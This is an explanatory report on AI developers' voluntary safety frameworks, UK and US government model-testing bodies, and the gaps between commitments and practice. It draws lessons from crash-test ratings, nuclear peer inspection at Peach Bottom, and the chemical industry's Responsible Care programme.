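# AI developers' safety commitments, government testing bodies and the pressure of competition

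## Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and government testing bodies

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Since 2023, frontier developers have promised to test their most capable models for severe dangers and, in many cases, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Over the same period, Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up government bodies that also test the models. Most of this is voluntary. The companies wrote the promises, and they usually decide whether government testers get access to a model before its public release.

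### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing for severe risks and responding to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them element by element.

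The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's framework at that date had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Besides weapons, the most common thresholds concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

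Tests, usually called evaluations, show whether a model has reached a threshold. The hard part is drawing out everything the model can do. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so a tester who stops at the first refusal hasn't established what the model can do. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. They include filters that block dangerous requests and security around the model's weights, the file of numbers from which a thief could run a copy. Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready.

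According to METR, all twelve frameworks described safeguards for release, nine set a condition for halting a release, and eight set one for halting development. All twelve provided for later revision. Some were worded much more firmly than others. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not mitigate the danger, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Outsiders therefore need to read a company's safety framework to know how much it commits the company to.

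A framework is usually a voluntary commitment, like the pledges that companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint that it misled customers or investors, but no official can order it to keep its promise. A legal duty comes from a statute and can be enforced by a public authority, though its content can be close to that of a voluntary commitment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but leaves them much of the choice over what it contains, including the thresholds it must describe.

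### One release from training to publication

In a hypothetical example, a company called Halden has a model called Halden 4. Halden's framework includes a biology threshold much like Anthropic's and a promise not to release any model above it until safeguards are in place.

Training takes some months. Halden's engineers test snapshots of the model during this time, partly for early warning and partly because some frameworks set conditions on training. OpenAI's, for instance, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. Outsiders usually see nothing at this stage. Halden's staff may already be using the model in their own work, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer.

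When training ends, Halden runs its full tests. The team switches off the model's refusals, gives it tools, and asks two groups of students to plan laboratory work, one with the model's help and one without. The assisted group does clearly better. Halden's threshold is "significant" help, with no numerical cutoff, so the safety team has to judge whether the model has crossed it. The team concludes that it has. The company builds a filter for dangerous biology questions and tightens security around the model's weights.

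Three weeks before the planned launch, Halden sends the model to the British and American government testing bodies for pre-deployment testing, under voluntary agreements. It supplies one version without the filter, so the testers can see what the model can do, and one with it, so they can see how well the protection holds. The British testers get round the filter in two days and tell Halden how.

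Halden's executives must now decide whether to delay the launch and repair the filter, launch on time and repair it later, shelve the model, or offer it only to selected customers. According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Anthropic took the last course with Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The testers' finding is advisory, and Halden 4 doesn't need government approval to go on sale.

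Suppose Halden repairs the filter and launches a week late. It publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests, alongside the model. Halden largely decides how much information about the outside testing goes in the card. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Halden also keeps adjusting the model, so a conclusion that was correct when the model was tested may be misleading a month later. The government bodies can keep testing after launch and send Halden their findings, but Halden could not recall the model in response if it had published the weights for anyone to download.

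### What the testing bodies can and cannot do

A government testing body is a state organisation that evaluates AI models, usually without power to block their release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for founding it: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments can run certain national-security tests, which draw on very sensitive knowledge. The institute has more than a hundred technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

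It is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. The report's list of ten gaps in British arrangements includes the lack of statutory powers to obtain a model and to restrict or halt its deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had asked in July for a dedicated regulator with both kinds of power, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

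British ministers have mostly had to ask AI developers to control risks. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That may change under an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats, but Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring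 independent testing of advanced models.

The American body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has officially been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on the models they supply, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing foreign systems, and guarding American companies against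 foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

Ball and Frazier think existing law probably does not let a president order companies to submit their models for vetting. The likeliest basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to require model testing, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. The act lets the government direct contracts needed for national defence, support production of critical materials and collect information from firms, for example by inspecting their books. Ball and Frazier argue that requiring firms to hand over AI models for vetting fits none of these powers well. A commentary in Just Security similarly argues that a compulsory permit would need a statute and that courts would quickly stop one imposed without it.

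President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats this clause as the most important. But a government can also put pressure on companies without using formal powers, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting arrangement voluntary in name only.

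ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards.

### Four gaps

People who complain that companies' safety practices don't match their promises may mean any of four things. Each requires different evidence, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

The conduct gap is the difference between what a developer promises and what it does. For example, Halden might promise to test before every release and then launch a model with half the tests unfinished. Competition widens the gap because testing takes time and skilled people. When a rival is about to launch, each extra week of testing costs sales, while the benefit, an accident that never happens, is invisible. Outsiders may not notice the omission because they see only the published results and have to trust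 that the company ran every test it promised.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it, which creates a revision gap between the old text and the new. Suppose a developer's threshold compares its model with the tools of 2021, and the developer changes the comparison to rival models already on sale. A model that used to cross the threshold might no longer do so, though its abilities are the same. A strict rule is easier for a leading company to keep while no rival is close behind. Once others catch up, the rule puts the company at a greater disadvantage, and amending the document is lawful and fairly easy. Not every revision weakens a commitment, however, and METR expects frameworks to change as developers learn more about the risks and how to measure them. To tell whether a revision weakens a commitment, one has to check whether the new text permits something that the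 old one forbade.

The access gap is the difference between the access that testers are promised and the access they get. Testers may receive a model late, receive a version that differs from the one on sale, or have too few days to work on it. Developers have reason to shorten testing when they are in a hurry and to restrict it when they are guarding trade secrets. Rivalry between states also affects access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. A government that fears losing access altogether is also badly placed to insist on seeing models early. When Reynolds turned down compulsory testing, he argued in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) that if Britain passed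 such a law alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad.

The last gap, the decision gap, is between a test finding and the decision on release. Halden's testers got round the filter. If Halden had launched that week without repairing it, the company would still have kept its promise to allow outside testing, but the testing would have changed nothing. Findings tend to arrive when the launch date is fixed and delay is most expensive, and competition makes delay more expensive still. A company that launches despite a finding isn't necessarily reckless, since testers can be wrong and the company may have good reasons to disagree. But if both the finding and the company's reasons stay private, nobody outside can judge whether those reasons were good.

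### What could narrow them

Ball and Frazier give most weight to reputation as a reason for developers to cooperate with testing. They say no company wants the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", and they imagine a model with strong hacking skills appearing days before an election and the losers blaming it for the result. A developer that had given CAISI two or three weeks with the model would be in a far better position. They add that cooperation helps to keep compulsory review away. The argument from reputation is plausible for the access gap but weaker for the decision gap, because agreeing to a test is public and earns credit, while ignoring a confidential result harms a developer's reputation only if the result leaks or something goes wrong. The threat of compulsory review also loses some force if, as Ball and Frazier hold, the president lacks the authority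 to impose it without Congress.

Customers might pay for safety, which would give competing developers a reason to take care. Hospitals, banks and defence ministries have plenty to lose from an unreliable model, but they cannot reward safety if they have no way to check it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors with access to non-public information, and want governments to include audit requirements in their own purchasing. Investors and insurers also have money at stake and little information about how safe the models are.

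Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused, is relevant to all four gaps because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to test properly, whatever its framework currently requires. That reason is weaker if victims can't show which model caused the harm, or if the damages would exceed what the company could pay, leaving others to bear the rest. Insurance could make the company pay part of the cost in advance, through premiums. The law here is unsettled. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among Britain's gaps, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

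## Car crash ratings and nuclear peer inspection since 1978

Reputation, buyers and insurers have changed companies' conduct before. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do well in crash tests that no law required them to pass, and American electricity companies let a body they had created inspect and grade their nuclear plants. Bad results could not take a car off sale or close a reactor. The crash testers published their results, which gave carmakers something to compete over, whereas the nuclear inspectors kept their grades confidential and relied on chief executives to put pressure on each other. Most of the electricity companies had local monopolies and did not compete for each other's customers.

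### The crash tests

The US government's crash ratings grew out of a 1972 law that called for information to help buyers compare how well cars protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, ran the first tests in 1978 under its New Car Assessment Program. The legal standard required the forces on a dummy's head, chest and thighs to stay under fixed limits in a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. The rating test used the same kind of crash at 35 miles an hour. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the faster crash involved 36 per cent more energy, enough to reveal differences between cars that all met the legal minimum.

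The rating test has no pass mark. NHTSA first published the dummies' injury readings, then devised the star ratings after congressional committees asked for something buyers could follow. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2005) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, each extra star in the frontal test means a lower chance of serious head or chest injury to someone wearing a seat belt. NHTSA buys the basic version of each car from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers cannot refuse the test or send in a specially prepared car. For the legal standard, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks only some of them.

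Buyers could learn the ratings without visiting the agency's website. *Consumer Reports*, a magazine with about four million subscribers, used the results in its own safety scores. Carmakers told GAO that the ratings had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star ratings.

Fewer than a quarter of cars met the legal injury limits at the higher speed in the first model year, but more than 60 per cent of 1986 to 1991 models did. Of the vehicles NHTSA crashed in 2004, over 95 per cent earned four or five stars, so the ratings gave buyers little help in choosing between cars and makers little to gain from improving their scores. By then the government had decided to raise the speed of the legal test to 35 miles an hour for vehicles built from September 2007, which turned a voluntary target into a legal minimum.

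The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurance companies fund, began a second set of crash ratings in 1995, grading cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first test, 40 per cent of the car's front hit the barrier, which strains the car's body more than its belts and airbags. When most models did well, the institute added a harder test in 2003, in which a barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or sport utility vehicle hit the car's side. It chose that shape because such vehicles often strike people's heads in real collisions. Of 27 vehicles it rated poor in the side test, 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA, whose barrier was lower and whose side rating left out head injuries.

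In 2012 the institute introduced the small overlap test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact largely misses the structure that engineers had built to absorb it. Claims Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned a good or acceptable rating. The institute rated four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4.

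### What carmakers changed

By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Carmakers redesign their models every few years anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the test prompted the changes. Crashes on the passenger's side, which nobody had been testing, provide better evidence. The institute crashed seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on that side, and only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

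The RAV4 was probably strong on the left and weak on the right because testers had examined only the left side in the small overlap test. The institute found support for this explanation when it repeated its older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model, and saw little difference between the sides. Its engineer pointed out that many models sell worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the right-hand side. No foreign programme did the same for the small overlap test. Because the comparison is between two sides of the same model, other changes in the car market that year are unlikely to explain the difference.

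The same crashes show how narrowly companies can respond to a test. The institute had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that got improvements into more vehicles sooner, and it introduced a passenger-side version of the test in 2017. Back seats had a similar history. WBHM's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* reports that, after decades of tests with dummies only in the front, the risk of death in a frontal crash had become 46 per cent higher in the rear than in the front. The institute added protection of rear passengers to its original test in 2022.

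### How many lives the ratings saved

Death rates by model are a poor measure of how well a car protects its occupants, because models attract different drivers. Kahane's 1994 NHTSA study, *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, gives the example of the Chevrolet Corvette, which had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars in the late 1980s, compared with 60 for the Volvo 740 and 760. Kahane therefore looked only at head-on collisions between two cars in which at least one driver died. Both cars are in the same crash, so it doesn't matter who was driving badly. Which driver survives depends mainly on the two cars, their weights, and the drivers' age and sex.

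Kahane found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars matched a model that NHTSA had tested. He used car weight and the drivers' age and sex to estimate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars, then compared the estimates with the actual deaths. In 125 of the collisions, one car had scored above 56 g for the force on the dummy's chest and the other had scored 56 g or below. Eighty drivers died in the cars above 56 g, where he expected 68.2, and 74 died in the other cars, where he expected 77.6. The risk of death was therefore 19 per cent lower in the cars with the lower chest scores, calculated as 1 − (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2). The reduction was 26 per cent with a score that combined head, chest and thigh readings, though Kahane chose the weights in that score to fit these same collisions.

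Belted drivers in head-on crashes had a 24 per cent lower risk of death in cars from model years 1987 to 1991 than in those from 1979 to 1982, as test scores also improved. Kahane stated plainly that the study does not show that the ratings caused these changes, and that a new federal rule requiring automatic protection, such as airbags, was also pushing carmakers to improve safety.

Congress's auditors at GAO were less impressed with the test itself. *Highway Safety* (1995) compared NHTSA's results with those of manufacturers who had run essentially the same crash on the same models. The two tests gave the same number of stars only about half the time, and differed by two or more in 8 per cent of cases. When the auditors sorted models into fifths by test score, the worst fifth had clearly higher death rates on the road, while the other four did not differ significantly from one another.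 A buyer therefore learned little from the difference between three stars and four. But the test did identify the most dangerous cars, whose makers most needed to act.

The insurers' tests have a similar record. When the small overlap programme began, about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one. Nearly all now earn a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver characteristics. The benefit is probably larger in small overlap crashes, which the crash records do not identify separately.

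A much bigger number appeared in June 2026. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put the total at 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each test they compared the death rate in good-rated vehicles with the rate in all lower-rated ones. They then estimated how many more people would have died each year if the share of good vehicles on the road had stayed where it was at the start:

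lives saved = D × E × (g − g₀) ÷ (1 − E × g)

Here D is the number of deaths that year, E is the proportion by which a good rating lowers the death rate, g is the current share of vehicles rated good and g₀ is the original share. If 1,000 people died, a good rating cut the death rate by 20 per cent, and the share rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the formula gives 195 lives saved.

The whole calculation depends on E, which the authors estimated from deaths per registered vehicle, the kind of measure that Kahane distrusted. They separated belted from unbelted occupants but did not adjust for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight. This method gave reductions of 20 and 25 per cent for the small overlap test, well above the 12 per cent in the adjusted study, even though that study compared good vehicles with only the very worst. The two studies used different denominators, so the figures aren't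 strictly comparable, but the higher unadjusted figures are a reason for caution, as is the fact that the institute was judging its own programme.

Separating the effect of the ratings from everything else that made cars safer is harder still. Schumacher and colleagues left out vehicles without front airbags. They also left out vehicles without side airbags or electronic stability control from the dates when federal rules covered those features. Before they separated belted from unbelted occupants, changing these restrictions moved the total only between about 50,000 and 55,000. They also argue that when NHTSA added a side test against a pole, for 2012 models, about 90 per cent of the vehicles the institute had rated already had a good side rating, so that federal test can't have produced those designs. This argument is fair for the side test but weaker for frontal crashes, where federal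 rules and NHTSA's ratings had been in place for years.

The death rate also depends on things other than ratings. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* reports 36 driver deaths a year per million registered vehicles for 2017 models, up from 28 for 2011 models, while small overlap ratings were improving quickly. There is strong evidence that testers changed the design of cars and that the better designs protect people. But nobody has established how many of the lives saved are due to the ratings, and how many to regulation and to engineering that would have come anyway.

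### How utilities inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Each utility had an interest in how the others ran their plants, since another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO could only inspect, grade and persuade, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licensed the plants and could shut them down.

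INPO's work is normally hidden from the public, but one case is well documented. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter about the Peach Bottom plant to the board of its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president forwarded the letter and its attachments to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The documents describe how a team of INPO staff and "peer evaluators" watched daily work at the plant, judged it against written performance objectives, and recorded findings and recommendations. At a meeting at the end of the visit, INPO gave its conclusions to the chief executive in person. INPO also placed the plant in an overall category, with 5 as the lowest. A plant in the lower categories could expect an earlier return visit and a progress check in between.

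The public did not see the grade, but the insurer could see the report. As a condition of insurance, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited had asked the company to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company had done so in November 1984. Other utilities also had insight into the plant. Several of them co-owned Peach Bottom, and all of these were members of INPO.

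### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that people at the plant doubted head office would back them if they tried. INPO returned sooner than usual, in December 1985, and put the plant in category 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low." Management was so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate sent a special letter about it. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor, he travelled to Philadelphia to see the two executives privately.

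The NRC, the federal regulator, was giving the same warnings. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it blamed on inattention and complacency, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive in private. The company drew up improvement plans. INPO inspected the plant again that autumn, found some progress, and raised its rating to category 4.

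Late in 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric, with at least one on each shift, to make the plant's operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers found people asleep in the control room and reported it to the company's management, then to the NRC when nothing changed. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors at the plant to shut down. It later explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

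In April the chief executive asked INPO to assemble a five-member industry panel to advise on recovery. The panel had little success at first. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly discussed with the panel and that dealt mainly with the operators. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the underlying approach to running reactors had not changed and probably would not. In September the chief operating officer countered that an outside consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant and cleared head office. The firm's president rang Pate the next day to say that the opposite was true and that he had told the company so weeks earlier.

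The company nevertheless took its version to a public meeting with the NRC on 14 September, and the commission rejected it. A spokesman called the chairman's rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant that month and returned it to category 5. In October a second team, accompanied by two executives from other utilities, reported on head office. The chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

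By December Pate was asking for the records of the company's internal investigation. The company resisted, then let an INPO manager read them. The records were seven inches of interview notes, with no written analysis. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, others when it was understaffed, and fights with rubber bands and balls of paper.

Pate sent his letter of 11 January 1988 to the board, bypassing the executives. He called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed senior management for it, and noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had been held to account. He also asked the company to pass the letter to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC. Austin wrote in his covering note to the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues but that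 senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019), a watchdog group. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* included an open letter in which the chief executive told employees that a change of culture had to begin at the very top. The reactors were still shut in October 1988, when the NRC published its assessment of that plan.

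INPO had diagnosed the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, but its private warnings failed to cure it. Its inspectors also missed the worst of it, and they raised the plant's grade less than five months before the NRC closed it. Only engineers who worked beside the operators on every shift found out about the sleeping. The NRC's letters and fine also failed, and the company gave way only after the NRC stopped the reactors. INPO's judgment then carried far more weight, because the board needed the NRC's consent to restart and Pate made sure that the NRC, the insurer and the co-owners all knew what he thought.

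Peach Bottom may make peer inspection look less effective than it is. If a chief executive at another plant responded to a poor grade by fixing the problems, no public letter would record it. The confidentiality that encouraged utilities to be open with INPO also prevents anyone from testing its grades against accidents, as Kahane tested the crash scores against deaths.

### Conditions for influence without a licence

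Both assessors depended on circumstances that AI testers have only in part.

| Condition | Crash ratings | INPO | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers buy the car | Utilities admit inspectors, and the insurer wants their reports | Developers decide before release; outsiders can test many models afterwards |
| A repeatable test | Fixed speed, barrier and dummies | Written objectives, with much left to judgment | Easy to rerun on an unchanged model, but no common method |
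| Comparable results | Public stars and ratings | Numbered grades, confidential | No shared scale |
| People who respond | Buyers, and makers who advertise | Chief executives, insurer, co-owners | Few outsiders know enough to respond |
| A regulator behind the assessor | Legal minimum for every car | NRC can close a plant | No licensing body in the United States or Britain |
| A check against real harm | Records of fatal crashes | Records of errors and equipment failures | Little data on the gravest harms |

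AI tests are easier to repeat than crash tests. When NHTSA crashed 12 consecutively built Chevrolet Citations, the head-injury readings varied widely. Two copies of an AI model are identical, and a tester can put the same question to them thousands of times at little cost. But there is no agreement on what to test. OpenAI and Anthropic word their biology thresholds differently, so a model that stays under one might cross the other, and buyers can't compare models by star rating as they can with cars. ABC News reports that the American testing body has also stopped publishing its research, so its findings are no longer available for comparison.

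Testers have more trouble getting the access they need to AI models than to cars. They can buy a car from a dealer without anyone's permission, and they can subscribe to a released model in much the same way, although the developer can close the account. A car's first buyers face only a small risk before its crash rating is published, but if a model can help someone build a weapon, a result that arrives after release may be too late. Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent. INPO also needed consent, and it got it from companies that shared a reputation and did not compete for customers, with an insurer asking for the reports. AI developers may share a reputation, but they compete directly and have secrets to protect.

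Crash ratings also appealed to buyers' self-interest, because they showed how likely people were to be hurt in their own car. They did nothing for people in the other car, and GAO cites experts who think the tests may have put those people in more danger, because makers stiffened large vehicles to improve their scores. In frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van, almost four times as many people died in the car as in the truck or van. Many of the dangers that AI safety frameworks address also fall on people other than the buyer. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to be reliable, but has no particular reason to pay more for one that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen. Published ratings could therefore make developers compete on reliability but do much less to reduce the risk to everyone else. Pressure to reduce that risk would have to come from insurers or a regulator.

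## Chemical plants, diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX, 1988 to 2020

A regulator with strong powers can still miss what a company is doing. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States under federal certificates, with software that cheated the emissions test. Boeing's 737 MAX had held a federal certificate for 19 months when the first of two crashed. American chemical companies promised to pollute less at the request of their trade association, which let them assess their own progress. No regulator enforced that promise.

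### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the American public did not distinguish one company from another. The trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Accounts date its launch to 1988 or 1989. All of the association's roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to take part.

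*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes what the members promised. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to set up certain procedures but chose their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival companies can punish each other.

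Competition discouraged companies from cleaning up their plants, because a company that did so bore the cost alone while its rivals shared the benefit of the industry's better reputation. Each member could save money by leaving the effort to others. Membership also protected companies, since after an accident they could point to the programme as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. That protection was most useful to the companies with the worst practices. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the weakest performers because outsiders cannot tell them from the rest, and moral hazard when members then make less effort because membership protects them.

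### Which companies joined, and what they did next

King and Lenox looked for both problems in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that factories release. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

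Adding up pounds of pollution would have told them little, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. They therefore divided the amount of each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Next they estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release in that year:

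excess emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size and branch

A plant with a positive figure was dirtier than its peers. Each company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

Companies with higher excess emissions and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but there are other possible reasons. Dirty companies may have joined to learn from cleaner ones, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Members were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones leaving after 1990.

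Members then reduced their excess emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm and more confident that it had not helped.

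Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, made a stronger attempt to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Their method relied on companies joining as a whole while each plant has its own pollution. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper or more useful for the company. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, though the pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise change what that plant releases. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect of membership by comparing plants whose chance of membership differed for reasons like this.

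Plants in the programme had toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 per cent higher than they would have had outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled between three and four years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption about the New Jersey and Louisiana plants. It would understate the harm if Dow used its new cleaner equipment at both, and overstate it if Dow moved its dirtiest production south. The earlier version, with fewer plants, found an increase in only some of its calculations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

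The best evidence for the programme comes from accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. The results for accidents and pollution probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow good safety advice even if nobody checks. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

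### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, rang 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, who looked at each company's procedures but did not audit the company or check whether it obeyed the law. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

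In 2002 the association approved certification by independent auditors, and made it compulsory from 2005. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that an industry representative answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to the new management system and to outside checks on security. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's work with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

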